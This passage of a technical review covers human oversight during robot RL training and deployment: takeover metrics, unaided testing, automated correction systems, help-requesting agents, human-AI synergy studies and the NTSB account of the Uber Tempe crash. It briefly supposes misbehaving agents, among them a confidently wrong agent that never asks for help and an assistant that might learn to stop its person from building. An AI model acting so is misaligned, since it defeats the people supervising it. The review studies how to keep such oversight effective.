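Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs*, use a simpler rule. They divide each episode by who was in control and label only the robot's stretch after the last takeover as a success or failure. They leave the robot's earlier stretches unlabeled and use the person's actions as examples to imitate. On three two-armed tasks, their full method raised a pretrained model's success from 36%, 44% and 12% to 92%, 88% and 38%. The experiments don't isolate the effect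 of this rule, because the method also changed how training weights each action. Success in the last stretch also doesn't show that the robot could have reached the starting position of that stretch alone, because the person prepared it.

### What success with takeovers shows

Suppose a robot succeeds in 95 of 100 episodes and a person takes over in 30 of them. In the other 70 episodes the robot had no help. If all five failures were among those 70, it succeeded unaided in 65. In general,

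unaided successes ≥ successes − episodes with a takeover

The trial therefore shows only that at least 65% of episodes succeeded unaided. The robot might have done much better alone, since some takeovers may have been unnecessary.

This calculation needs the share of episodes with a takeover. Many papers instead report the share of steps under human control, which is usually much smaller. *Training in Deployment* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person controlled 3.69% of the steps while a robot practised inserting a screwdriver bit. That averages just over a second per episode across the 41 episodes kept. The person may have taken over in every episode, which would make the lower bound on unaided success zero.

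The logs therefore have to record who was in control at each moment. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, recommends logging the robot's autonomous segments, the takeovers and the segments after the robot resumes control separately. It also recommends recording what triggered each takeover, which actions the policy proposed, which ones the robot carried out and how the episode ended. It counts an episode with a takeover as assisted even if the robot finishes the task itself.

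### Four checks

A team can start by plotting the takeover rate during training, per episode and per step. A rate that stays high is a clear sign of dependence, but a low rate is weaker evidence of independence. When *ReF-HIL*'s cable-routing robot was trained with an added imitation penalty, a person controlled only 11.3% of the steps by the end, but the robot completed just 45% of episodes by itself. Gu and colleagues also treat the takeover rate as a measure of the supervisor's workload and say that it doesn't measure autonomy.

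The team should next test the robot with nobody able to step in. They should stop training, switch off any automatic helpers and start the robot from the same range of positions as before. An emergency stop has to remain, but each use should count as a failure. *ReF-HIL* ran 60 such tests per task, Liu et al. ran 50, and Gu and colleagues ran 20. Even 50 successes in 50 tests are compatible with a failure rate of up to 6%.

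If people will keep supervising the robot, the team should then repeat the supervised trial with a new operator. Someone who has trained a robot for hours may place objects where it handles them well, or step in just before it fails in a familiar way. If takeovers rise or success falls with a new operator, the earlier results depended partly on the first operator's habits. This check is easier to interpret after the unaided test, because two operators may have different standards for stepping in.

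The last check is to start the robot from the states where people used to take over, which the logs should identify. A robot can pass the ordinary unaided test because it rarely reaches these states, then fail when a worn socket or a new cable leads it there. The check also tests the critic. If the critic assigns a value of 0.54 to a jammed plug, but the robot frees and inserts the plug in only two of 20 attempts, the true value is at most 0.1. Recreating a jam is easy in a simulator but may damage a real machine, so the team may have to start the robot from a second or two before the mistake.

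### Automating the corrections

These checks tell a team when the person can leave. Some researchers want to remove the person's corrections from training as well.

Liu et al.'s system, AutoSERL, gets its corrections from one recorded demonstration. When the robot strays more than 2 centimetres from the recorded path, AutoSERL steers it to a nearby point further along the path. When the robot gets stuck near the target object, AutoSERL moves it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. Once the robot completes an episode with fewer than ten corrections, AutoSERL permanently switches off all help.

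This last rule is meant to prevent dependence. When Liu et al. left the help on while a robot learned to open a drawer, performance peaked after about 19,500 steps and then declined. They attribute the decline to over-reliance on the corrections and to a recovery routine that sometimes misclassified small movements as being stuck. The evidence comes from one task, but it shows that an agent can come to depend on a program's help as much as on a person's.

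With the rule in place, AutoSERL succeeded in 50 of 50 unaided tests on each of six tasks. SERL, a similar system without corrections, succeeded in 0 to 20 of the 50 tests per task after the same training time, although it had 20 demonstrations. AutoSERL's policy was also faster than the demonstration, inserting a plug in 54 steps rather than 99. But the main tests didn't vary the starting conditions, and when Liu et al. moved the plug's starting position during training, they had to leave the corrections on throughout.

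*UniIntervene* learns when to step in. One network estimates how close the robot is to success, as a value V between 0 and 1, and the program calculates a risk from its recent changes:

risk = (1 − V) × sum of recent shortfalls in progress

Suppose V should rise by 0.02 per step but has been stuck at 0.3 for five steps, leaving it 0.10 short. Ignoring a discount on older steps, the risk is (1 − 0.3) × 0.10, or 0.07. At V = 0.9, the same shortfall would give a risk of 0.01, so a short delay near the end is less likely to trigger a correction. When the risk is high enough, the program searches its memory of past takeovers for a similar situation and steers the robot towards a good state that followed it.

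Across five real tasks, the person's share of the training steps fell from 34.3% with HIL-SERL to 14.6%. The success rate rose from 81% to 88%, but with 20 tests per task, the seven-point difference could easily be due to chance. The design also lets the robot use the recovery module after training, so the success rate may not measure what the policy can do alone.

*UniIntervene++*, from the same group, keeps learning when to help as the policy improves. A scheduler chooses between three controllers: the policy, a routine that steers back to a demonstrated path, and a task program that combines movements such as grasping and holding, based on estimated object positions. Each use of the last two reduces the scheduler's reward, which discourages unnecessary help.

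The system also checks for dependence by periodically leaving the policy in control for a set number of steps and measuring its progress along the demonstrated path. If the demonstration covers 10 centimetres in that time and the required share is 70%, the robot has to advance 7 centimetres without straying too far from the path. After the policy passes several checks in a row, the unaided periods get longer. The paper doesn't count passing a check as success at the task, and it tests the policy separately. In a ring-moving task, the policy's success rate rose from 0% to 88% during training while its share of control rose from 36% to 91%.

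The group compared four methods on five tasks, with 60 tests per task:

| Method | Training steps under human control | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 54.0% | 83.7% |
| AutoSERL | 14.3% | 73.7% |
| UniIntervene | 18.8% | 83.7% |
| UniIntervene++ | 0.8% | 89.7% |

With UniIntervene++, a person or a program corrected the robot in 56% of training steps, about as often as the person alone did with HIL-SERL, so the total amount of help hardly changed. Most of the knowledge also came from outside the policy. Without the task program, success on the two tasks examined fell to zero because the robot almost never produced a successful attempt to learn from.

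Gu and colleagues keep the human operator but use the operator's corrections sooner. Their system, TIDE, trains a large pretrained model while the robot works, using supervised learning without a critic, and gives the robot an updated version after every five successful episodes. TIDE labels each 50-step sequence of actions by whether a person or the policy produced it, and discards mixed sequences. The model trains on both kinds but is given the "person" label when it controls the robot, so it can learn from the policy's actions without treating them all as worth copying.

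Each task took less than an hour. In 20 unaided tests, the robot completed an average of 80% of the stages of the bit-insertion task, compared with 65% when the researchers removed the labels. A version that collected all the data first and trained afterwards did about as well, so the main benefit of training during deployment is getting improvements sooner.

People still have work to do in all four systems:

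| System | Source of the corrections | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| AutoSERL | One demonstration | Record it, choose two recovery points on it and mark attempts as successes or failures |
| UniIntervene | A module trained on earlier attempts and takeovers | Supply that experience and take over when the module can't recover |
| UniIntervene++ | A demonstrated path and a task program | Provide both and step in when the robot becomes unsafe |
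| TIDE | The operator | Supervise, take over and confirm each success |

### Agents that ask for help

Another way to reduce the person's work is to let the agent decide when it needs them. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, call this the Yield and Request Control problem and provide a benchmark for it. At each step, a coordination policy chooses whether the agent or an expert acts, including when the agent should take control back. The agent has mastered its training tasks alone and has never worked with the expert. It then faces unfamiliar tasks, such as larger mazes or harder levels of a video game.

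Every step under the expert's control has a price:

price = α × the expert's average reward per step

If the expert earns 10 points in 50 steps, the average is 0.2 points per step, and with α = 0.5 each step of help subtracts 0.1 points from the agent's score. There is no penalty at α = 0, while at α = 1 an agent that hands over the whole task scores about zero. The benchmark combines results for several values of α because the cost of an expert's time varies.

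Many of the methods ask for help when the agent's confidence falls below a threshold. If the threshold is 0.7 and the agent gives its best action a probability of 0.55, it asks. Setting the threshold is difficult because the expert isn't available during training. Danesh and colleagues therefore train a weaker copy of the agent on fewer tasks and use the original agent as a stand-in for the expert.

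Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods in 19 environments, and no method was best in more than three. Asking the expert at random, at a well-chosen frequency, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. A coordination policy trained with the expert on the test tasks did substantially better in ten environments, which shows that much better rules for when to ask exist. This policy usually worked better when its input included the situation itself than when it had only the agent's internal signals. Danesh and colleagues infer that an agent trained only to work alone doesn't acquire easily usable information about its own uncertainty.

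This is a serious problem when the agent is confidently wrong. An agent that gives a harmful action a probability of 0.97 won't ask for help at a threshold of 0.7. A threshold of 0.98 would make it ask, but it would also ask in many situations it can handle. If the agent is equally confident when right and when wrong, no threshold can separate its mistakes from its correct choices.

Random requests don't depend on the agent's confidence, so an agent that asks at a random 10% of steps has a 65% chance of asking at least once during a ten-step mistake. This may be one reason random asking did so well, though the benchmark doesn't test this explanation. The benchmark's detector for unfamiliar situations did significantly worse than the confidence rules in ten of the 19 environments, although such a detector seems a more sensible remedy than asking at random.

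The experts were also programs, which need no time to understand a situation before taking control, so people would probably be less useful when called at short notice. An agent that asks for help can save a person work, but a person or another system still has to be able to stop it when it doesn't ask.

### Is the person a bottleneck or a safeguard?

The case for removing human labour from training is strong when the work is routine. In the *UniIntervene++* comparison, HIL-SERL's operator controlled the robot for more than half of the training steps. Liu et al. found that AutoSERL learned to hang up a spoon in 35 minutes, while HIL-SERL took 70 with an operator present. Training a guard on vetoes can take even more of a person's time.

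The argument for keeping people in the loop is that they notice things that the reward and the demonstrations leave out. In the ring task, AutoSERL's robot closed its gripper but missed the ring. The program returned the robot to the demonstrated path, and it carried on without the ring. An operator would have seen the problem at once. UniIntervene++ recovered from the same mistake because its task program could reopen the gripper and try again, but somebody had to supply in advance the knowledge that an operator would have used on the spot. *UniIntervene* acknowledges that human supervision remains important for failures that are rare, unsafe or unlike the system's past experience.

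The evidence supports automating routine corrections but keeping a person as a guard. Routine mistakes recur, so a program can learn to correct them, and testing the policy without help can show whether it still needs correcting. The guard is necessary because no set of tests can cover failures nobody has foreseen. Keeping a guard also reduces the labour saved to less than the takeover rates suggest. In the ring task, the operator controlled the robot for about 24 seconds of a 131-minute training run, but somebody had to be ready to step in the rest of the time.

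## Testing whether person and agent do better together

An agent that succeeds on its own can still do worse with a person. The person may correct moves that were already right, get in the agent's way or wait for help that never comes. Testing the agent alone can't reveal this, and neither can a trial in which people always work with the agent.

### The three-arm test

A proper test measures how well the person alone, the agent alone and the two together do on the same tasks. Researchers then compare the team with whichever did better alone. Suppose people defend an airport in 64% of games, an agent in 80%, and the two together in 75%. The team does better than people alone but worse than the agent alone.

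| Comparison | Difference | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Team and person alone | 75 − 64 = +11 points | Augmentation |
| Team and the better of the two | 75 − 80 = −5 points | Synergy, which is negative here |

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) use these two terms in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* and point out that many studies measure only augmentation. In the example, the person does better with the agent's help, but the two together do worse than the agent alone, so the agent should work alone if defending the airport is the only goal.

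A person can rescue games the agent would have lost, but can also spoil games it would have won. If the agent wins 80% of its games alone, rescuing a quarter of its losses adds 5 percentage points and spoiling one in eight of its wins subtracts 10, which gives the 75% in the example. This agent wins four games for every one it loses, so for the team to outperform it, the share of losses the person rescues must be more than four times the share of wins they spoil. For an agent that wins 90%, it must be more than nine times, so synergy gets harder to achieve as agents improve.

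Small trials can easily miss a difference of five points. Researchers would need about 1,100 games in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting it. In a simulator, the agent can play many thousands of games alone, enough to measure its score precisely, and then about 530 games with people are enough. But these figures assume that every game is independent, and 530 games are weaker evidence if ten people play them than if a hundred do.

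People also improve with practice, so the order of the arms should vary between participants. Participants' expectations also affect results, especially in surveys. *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (2020) controlled for this by giving participants two copilots for a simulated spacecraft, labelled only A and B, one of which was a placebo. Participants strongly preferred the real copilot.

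An average can also hide the cases where the person matters. *Who Takes the Lead?* (2026) describes a maze in which an agent and a person each steer a figure towards the same target, and the game ends when either arrives. The researchers control how much the person can contribute by changing only the maze's geometry. Agents that did better alone also tended to involve the person more selectively, depending on the routes. In a trial with only one kind of maze, an agent that always consulted the person could look as good as one that did so only when it was useful.

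### The airport-defence study

Islam, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that people and agents working together do better than either alone. The paper appears to be another version of the drone study that settled on 30% demonstrations. In the simulator, five defending drones must catch an enemy drone before it reaches a restricted zone. The agent turns each drone one way or the other. A person sets waypoints by clicking on a map, and any drone without a waypoint returns to the agent's control. The enemy drone passes through three fixed waypoints in the simple scenario and one random waypoint in the complex one.

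| Who defends the airport | Wins, simple scenario | Wins, complex scenario |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 62% | 64% |
| A hand-written rule | 60% | 53% |
| Trained agent alone | About 90% | About 80% |
| People correcting the trained agent | Not tested | Not reported |

Islam and colleagues report no win rate for people and agent together, so their paper can't support its main conclusion. They also kept only the games that ended in a win, so readers can't calculate the team's win rate from those games.

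They did measure how well a new agent learns from the corrections. After training with 500 corrected games, it passed 80% in the complex scenario within 1,000 episodes. An agent that started from scratch needed 5,000 or more according to one passage and 3,500 according to another. The saving is smaller than it looks, because people were correcting an agent that had already finished training. If that training took 3,500 episodes, the two agents needed 4,500 in total.

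A fairer comparison is with 500 games that a trained agent played without corrections, since both sets of games required training an agent first. The new agent learned significantly better from the corrected games. These also covered a wider range of positions than games played by people or agents alone, which may explain the advantage. This is good evidence that corrections make useful training data. But the agent that learns from them defends the airport by itself. Islam and colleagues report that it did about 10% better than the one trained from scratch, so a team of person and agent would have a higher score to beat.

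The study's other evidence is a survey of the 11 people who finished, out of 30 who consented. They first controlled all five drones for 30 to 40 games, then corrected a trained agent for another 30 to 40. They reported significantly less mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration when correcting the agent, and rated their own performance higher.

Several problems make these answers hard to interpret:

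- Everyone did the correcting second, after a full round of practice with the interface.
- The questions asked people to compare each round with the previous one, but the first round had no previous one.
- The "performance" score is how successful people felt, not how many games they won.
- The agent won about 80% of its games without help, so a participant who never touched the mouse in the second round would have had very little work and a good result.

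Correcting a competent agent may plausibly still be less tiring than steering five drones. Whether the team wins more often than the agent alone remains untested, but it would be easy to test in the same simulator by varying the order of the rounds, counting every game and comparing their wins. Similarly, one rescue by an operator in the decoy attack of Arabneydi and colleagues doesn't establish a success rate.

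### Learning to work with a partner

In the airport simulator, a person corrects an agent that can do the whole job. Other researchers train agents to work beside a person as an equal, and usually test them in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Each soup they serve earns both of them 20 points.

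Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built this version to test self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. Self-play had produced agents that beat experts at competitive games such as Go, but this success may not carry over to teamwork, where an agent that expects perfect play can do badly with a weak partner. The paper illustrates this with two tiny games in which the agent assumes the other player is perfect. In the competitive game, it chooses a move that earns 3 points against a perfect opponent and 7 if the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it chooses a move that earns 8 points with a perfect partner but only 1 if the partner makes a mistake.

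Self-play agents, which train with copies of themselves, also settle on habits that people don't share. In one kitchen, they used only the top pot, so they waited there for soup while the person filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they acted as if everyone would walk in the same direction and kept colliding with the person until the person gave way.

Carroll and colleagues instead recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen and trained a program to imitate the players. They then trained an agent to play with this simulated human. In the test, 60 people played in five kitchens, each with one of three agents. The agent trained with the simulated human scored higher than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. The difference was significant overall but smaller than in simulation, probably because real people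 learned to work around the self-play agents' habits.

In Overcooked, where two cooks work together, the three-arm test has to compare a pair of people, a pair of agents and a mixed pair. Mixed pairs beat pairs of people in some kitchens. Pairs of agents did better still in simulation, generally outscoring even an agent paired with the exact simulated human it had trained with. If the only goal were to make as much soup as possible, replacing the person with a second agent would usually work best. Overcooked therefore tests how well an agent adapts to people, but provides little evidence that a team needs a person to score well.

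Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, replaced the simulated human with a variety of partners. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has two steps:

1. Train 32 self-play agents separately, so that they develop different habits, and save each one at the start, at about half of its final score and at the end.
2. Train a new agent to do as well as possible with all 96 of these partners, which no longer learn.

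The saved versions stand in for beginners, average players and experts. When the agent played with a program that imitates people, the team made 10.6 deliveries per game if the agent had trained with all three skill levels, but 4.7 if it had trained only with experts. The number of training partners mattered less. Using four self-play agents instead of 32 reduced deliveries to 8.4, and using 128 raised them slightly, to 10.8.

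In a trial with real people, 114 participants each played 20 one-minute games, and Fictitious Co-Play again made significantly more deliveries than self-play or an agent trained with a simulated human. Carroll and colleagues had thought it unlikely that their simulated human helped only by exposing the agent to more situations, but this result makes that explanation more plausible. However, Strouse and colleagues built the simulated human for their comparison from only five recorded games per kitchen, which may have weakened it.

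Participants also preferred the new agent, but preferences didn't always match scores. People liked the agent trained with a simulated human better than one trained in a group of 32 learning agents, although the two agents' teams did not differ significantly in score. A trial therefore needs to measure both preference and score.

### Newer trials

Researchers have kept improving these agents. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), each participant played three games, one with the new agent and one with each of two comparison agents. The games lasted four minutes, partly to let the researchers compare how well the agents adapted to a partner during a game. In *NestRL* (2026), 25 people played with a new agent and a comparison agent. Their scores rose from game to game with the new agent but stayed fairly flat with the other.

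*Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) extended the test to teams of two people and one agent. The latest trial, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), had each participant play with six agents and rate each one on measures such as how often it got in the way.

Few of these trials report how well people score without an agent. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) gives scores for a person playing alone and for a person with an expert human partner. Only one of its four agents beat the expert partner's average score of 3.25. This is weak evidence, because the result was barely significant (p = 0.045) and testing four agents made a chance finding more likely.

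| Overcooked trial | Participants | Agents compared | Comparison without an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | 60 | 3 | Pairs of people |
| Strouse and colleagues | 114 | 5 | None |
| *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* | 25 | 4 | One person alone; a person with an expert |
| *NestRL* | 25 | 2 | None |
| *Beyond Partner Diversity* | 30 | 3 | None |
| *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* | 73 | 6 | None |

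Trials without such a comparison can identify the best partner among the agents, but not whether people would have done as well without one.

### Working out what the person wants

An agent trained with varied partners can still fail when a person has a preference that none of those partners had. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a cook who dislikes onions and uses only tomatoes. The Fictitious Co-Play agent, whose training partners all tried to maximise the same score, did not adapt to this and made worthless soups that mixed onions and tomatoes.

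In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) use an assistance game, in which the person and agent share a reward but only the person knows what it depends on. The person builds a house in the video game Minecraft from a blueprint that the agent can't see. Each correct block adds 1 point to the shared reward, and each wrong one subtracts 1. There are more than 10^400 possible houses, so the agent has to infer the plan from what the person builds.

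An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that an assistant rewarded this way might learn to stop the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. One part of its network predicts which block belongs in each position, and another predicts the person's next action. The program uses both to simulate many possible sequences of moves and chooses the most promising. If it thinks a block is right with probability p, the expected reward for placing it is

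p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

At p = 0.7 this is 0.4, so building is worthwhile. At p = 0.4 it is −0.2, so the assistant is better off waiting or working elsewhere. When a person breaks a block in a wall that is too high, the assistant also lowers its estimate for the neighbouring blocks and removes them.

Laidlaw and colleagues needed a simulated human to train the assistant. Real people built 25% of a house in three minutes. Programs that only maximised the reward built about 80%, and assistants trained with them were the worst. A program that only imitated recorded people was too slow, building 9%. A program that combined imitation with planning built 26% and produced the best assistants.

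| Assistant for the simulated human | House completed | Building actions by the simulated human | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Trained to imitate an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The trial with real people is a good model for other trials. After a practice round, 16 participants each built the same house four times: alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human. The order varied between participants, and none of them knew which assistant they had. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the helpfulness of AssistanceZero at 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant at 1.7 and the expert at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

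An agent-only arm would make no sense here, because an assistant without the blueprint cannot know which house to build. The right comparison is therefore the person alone, and the team did better by saving the person work. It may not have saved time, since someone can place fewer blocks but spend longer watching the assistant.

### What other experiments on human-AI teams found

Vaccaro and colleagues collected 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. They express the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. If scores typically vary by 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

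| Experiments | Comparison | Average g |
|---|---|---|
| All | Team and person alone | 0.64 |
| All | Team and the better of the two | −0.23 |
| Person better than AI | Team and person alone | 0.46 |
| AI better than person | Team and AI alone | −0.54 |

On average, people did better with the AI than alone, but the team did worse than the better of the two working alone. Teams did better than either partner alone only when the person was the stronger one. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI.

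Their example is a set of experiments with the same design. The AI was right 73% of the time in both tasks shown here. The last column shows the calculated accuracy people could have reached by always choosing the right answer when either they or the AI had it, assuming that people's mistakes were unrelated to the AI's.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team | Best possible choice between the two |
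|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |

In both the bird and review tasks, a person and an AI had the potential to do better together than either could alone. People chose well enough in the bird task to achieve most of the possible gain, but in the review task they overruled the AI too often when it was right.

The type of task also made a difference. Teams did worse than the better partner working alone when they chose between fixed options (g = −0.27) and slightly better when they created something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19), though the gain was not significant. About 85% of the results came from choice tasks, so the overall average mainly describes those.

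The same researchers have since repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find, read and analyse the studies, with 1,955 results from 420 papers so far. Teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the results, about 9%, came from experiments that had also tested the AI alone, so most studies in the field still can't show whether a team does worse than the AI would by itself. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, and errors in the automated steps may have affected the figures.

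In the newer data, synergy was significantly better in teams where the person and the AI did different parts of the work. The 2024 review had found only three experiments that fixed such a division in advance. The newer result fits the argument about rescuing and spoiling, because a person who doesn't touch the AI's part can't spoil it. But studies that divide the work may differ from the others in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues call for controlled experiments.

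### Would practice help?

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a reply to the 2024 review, argues that the pessimistic average comes from paying too little attention to how people learn. People who have just started using an AI can't know when it is wrong, and many experiments end before they can learn this. The reply calls for experiments that give people the chance to learn.

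The objection is reasonable, but people don't improve with every agent just by practising. In the Overcooked studies of *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), pairs of people improved from game to game as they developed a shared strategy. People paired with an agent did not improve, although they gradually made more of the deliveries and left more of the cooking to the agent. In *NestRL*, scores rose with its own agent but stayed flat with the rival agent, even though the same participants played with both. Practice with the controls therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the results suggest that improvement also depends on the agent.

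If an agent is better than the person in every situation, practice can also teach the person at most to leave it alone, which makes the team as good as the agent but no better. Practice should help most when each partner is better at something and the person needs time to learn which partner is better at what.

### What carries over to continuous control

In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, a person reads an AI's advice and then decides. A person sharing control of a robot or a car has no time to compare two answers, because both partners act at once and each action changes what the other has to do. Even Overcooked, where players move one square at a time, is far simpler than steering a machine. The review's average losses and gains therefore can't be used to predict how well a shared-control system will do.

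Studies still need to compare the team with the better partner, and the arithmetic of rescuing and spoiling still applies. The finding about relative skill probably applies too, but in a different form, since the person has to judge when to take over instead of which answer to believe. People may not do this well. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that about 30% of takeovers left a robot arm further from its goal, even though their participants already knew how to steer robots.

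Direct evidence from continuous control is scarce. *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) used a real drone to compare people alone, a copilot alone (an agent that helps with the steering), and the two together. People alone rarely reached the landing pad. With the copilot, they landed far more often and crashed less. The team also landed significantly more often than the copilot alone, but crashed significantly more often. Only four people took part, so the paper treats the result as mainly anecdotal.

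Whether this team achieved synergy depends on how bad a crash is compared with a missed landing. Suppose a team lands in 80% of flights and crashes in 15%, while the copilot alone lands in 50% and crashes in 2%. Per 100 flights, the team makes 30 more landings but has 13 more crashes, so it does better than the copilot alone only if avoiding a crash is worth less than about 2.3 landings. That may be true of a toy drone but not of one carrying medicine. Researchers should decide how to weigh crashes against landings before the trial, because afterwards it is easy to pick the measure that favours the team.

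A more recent experiment, *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026), had 12 people steer a cursor with a game controller under five conditions. One had no assistance, and another let people set the amount of help. The program never steered alone, so the experiment can measure augmentation but not synergy.

Keeping a person involved can also be justified when the team is less accurate than the agent alone, if the team avoids the most harmful errors. Vaccaro and colleagues give radiology and bail decisions as examples, where a rare error can be extremely harmful. Suppose an agent alone makes ten small errors and one disastrous one in 1,000 decisions, while a team makes 30 small errors and no disastrous ones. If a disastrous error does as much harm as 100 small ones, the agent's errors do 110 units of harm and the team's only 30, although the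 team is wrong nearly three times as often. But the team has this advantage only if the person still notices the one disastrous error after hundreds of decisions that needed no correction.

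## Supervising the agent once it is at work

To prevent an accident, the supervisor of a working agent has to notice that something is wrong, understand what is about to happen, decide to step in and act. All of this has to happen while the machine can still stop:

notice + understand + decide + act ≤ time until it is too late to stop

During training, a late takeover usually wastes some data or bends a part, and failures are frequent enough to keep the operator alert. Once trained, an agent may run for weeks without failing, and the operator then has to catch the first failure within seconds.

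One of the best-documented failures of human supervision is the crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's software detected and classified objects, predicted their paths and planned a route around them. It was not a reinforcement learning system, but a trained policy could just as easily be supervised in the same way. Uber had designed the automation to rely on one human supervisor, who was inattentive, and had no effective check on her attention.

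### The last six seconds in Tempe

The car was driving itself at about 44 mph at night on a street-lit road. The pedestrian was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
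| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle", and never predicts that she will enter its path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Finds her partly in its lane and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Registers an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up at about this time |
| 0.2 | Sounds its first alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
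| 0.02 | Gives up control | Begins to steer |
| 0.7 after impact | – | Brakes |

Every time the classification changed, the software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was walking across the road. Uber had added the one-second pause because it worried about false alarms. The pause gave the software time to check the danger and the operator time to take over, but the car didn't alert the operator when the pause began. After the pause, the strongest braking that Uber allowed could no longer prevent the collision. The system was designed not to brake hard in that case, even to soften the impact, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

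The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, 74 metres from the crash site. At full braking it needed about 21 metres to stop, which leaves 2.7 seconds at 44 mph for all four steps. The NTSB's own figure, measured from the end of the curve, is a more cautious 1.9 seconds. It seems to subtract the full braking time, although a braking car covers only half the distance it would cover in that time at constant speed.

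The operator lost most of her time before the first step because she wasn't looking at the road for five of the last six seconds. The car gave no sign that it had misread the scene, which made the situation harder to understand than it should have been. Uber expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not whenever the software made an error, which delays the decision to act. Once she looked up, she took about a second to turn the wheel and 1.7 seconds to brake.

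Nineteen minutes earlier, the car had sounded an alert because it was handing back control, and she had taken control three seconds later. These times come from one person on one night, so they don't show how quickly the average driver would respond. But a car at 44 mph travels 59 metres in three seconds, and a warning 0.2 seconds before impact is too late for any driver. The *GAINS* video test showed that people's timing is inconsistent even when they are paying full attention.

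### Why people miss the rare failure

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down, and looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but it also called her distraction a typical effect of complacency and criticised Uber for having no effective measures against it.

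The research the NTSB cites found complacency in simulated industrial plants, air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. It also found that people are less likely to notice a failure when failures are rare, so supervisors get worse at catching failures as the machine becomes more reliable. Fatigue doesn't explain the Tempe crash, since the operator had had the chance to sleep for seven hours and had been driving for about 45 minutes, and the NTSB found no evidence that she was tired.

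One reason for the effect is that inattention usually has no consequences. On the first lap that evening, the operator looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the road where the crash later happened, without incident. At its top speed of 45 mph, the car would cover more than 500 metres in that time. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times.

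Another reason is that even a good judge of danger raises mostly false alarms when danger is rare. Suppose a supervisor correctly judges 95% of dangerous situations and 95% of safe ones.

| Dangerous situations in 1,000 | Correct interventions | Unnecessary interventions | Share of interventions that were needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 45 | 68% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 50 | 2% |

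In the last row, the supervisor interrupts a machine that was working properly more than 50 times for every failure caught. Most people would start waiting for clearer evidence, which uses up the seconds they need to act.

A low takeover rate at the end of training is weak evidence of how well the same person will supervise the finished agent. An operator who corrects a robot every few minutes gets constant practice and reminders that it can fail, but loses both if the training works.

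### One person and many agents

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road, and the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. After installing a tablet that made recording easier, Uber gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB found that the change removed a layer of safety and increased the demands on the remaining operator, who sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

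Fleets of robots create pressure to go much further and give one person many machines. How far a company can go depends on whether the agents call for help. If they do, queueing theory gives the average wait:

average wait = N × R/ρ − T − R

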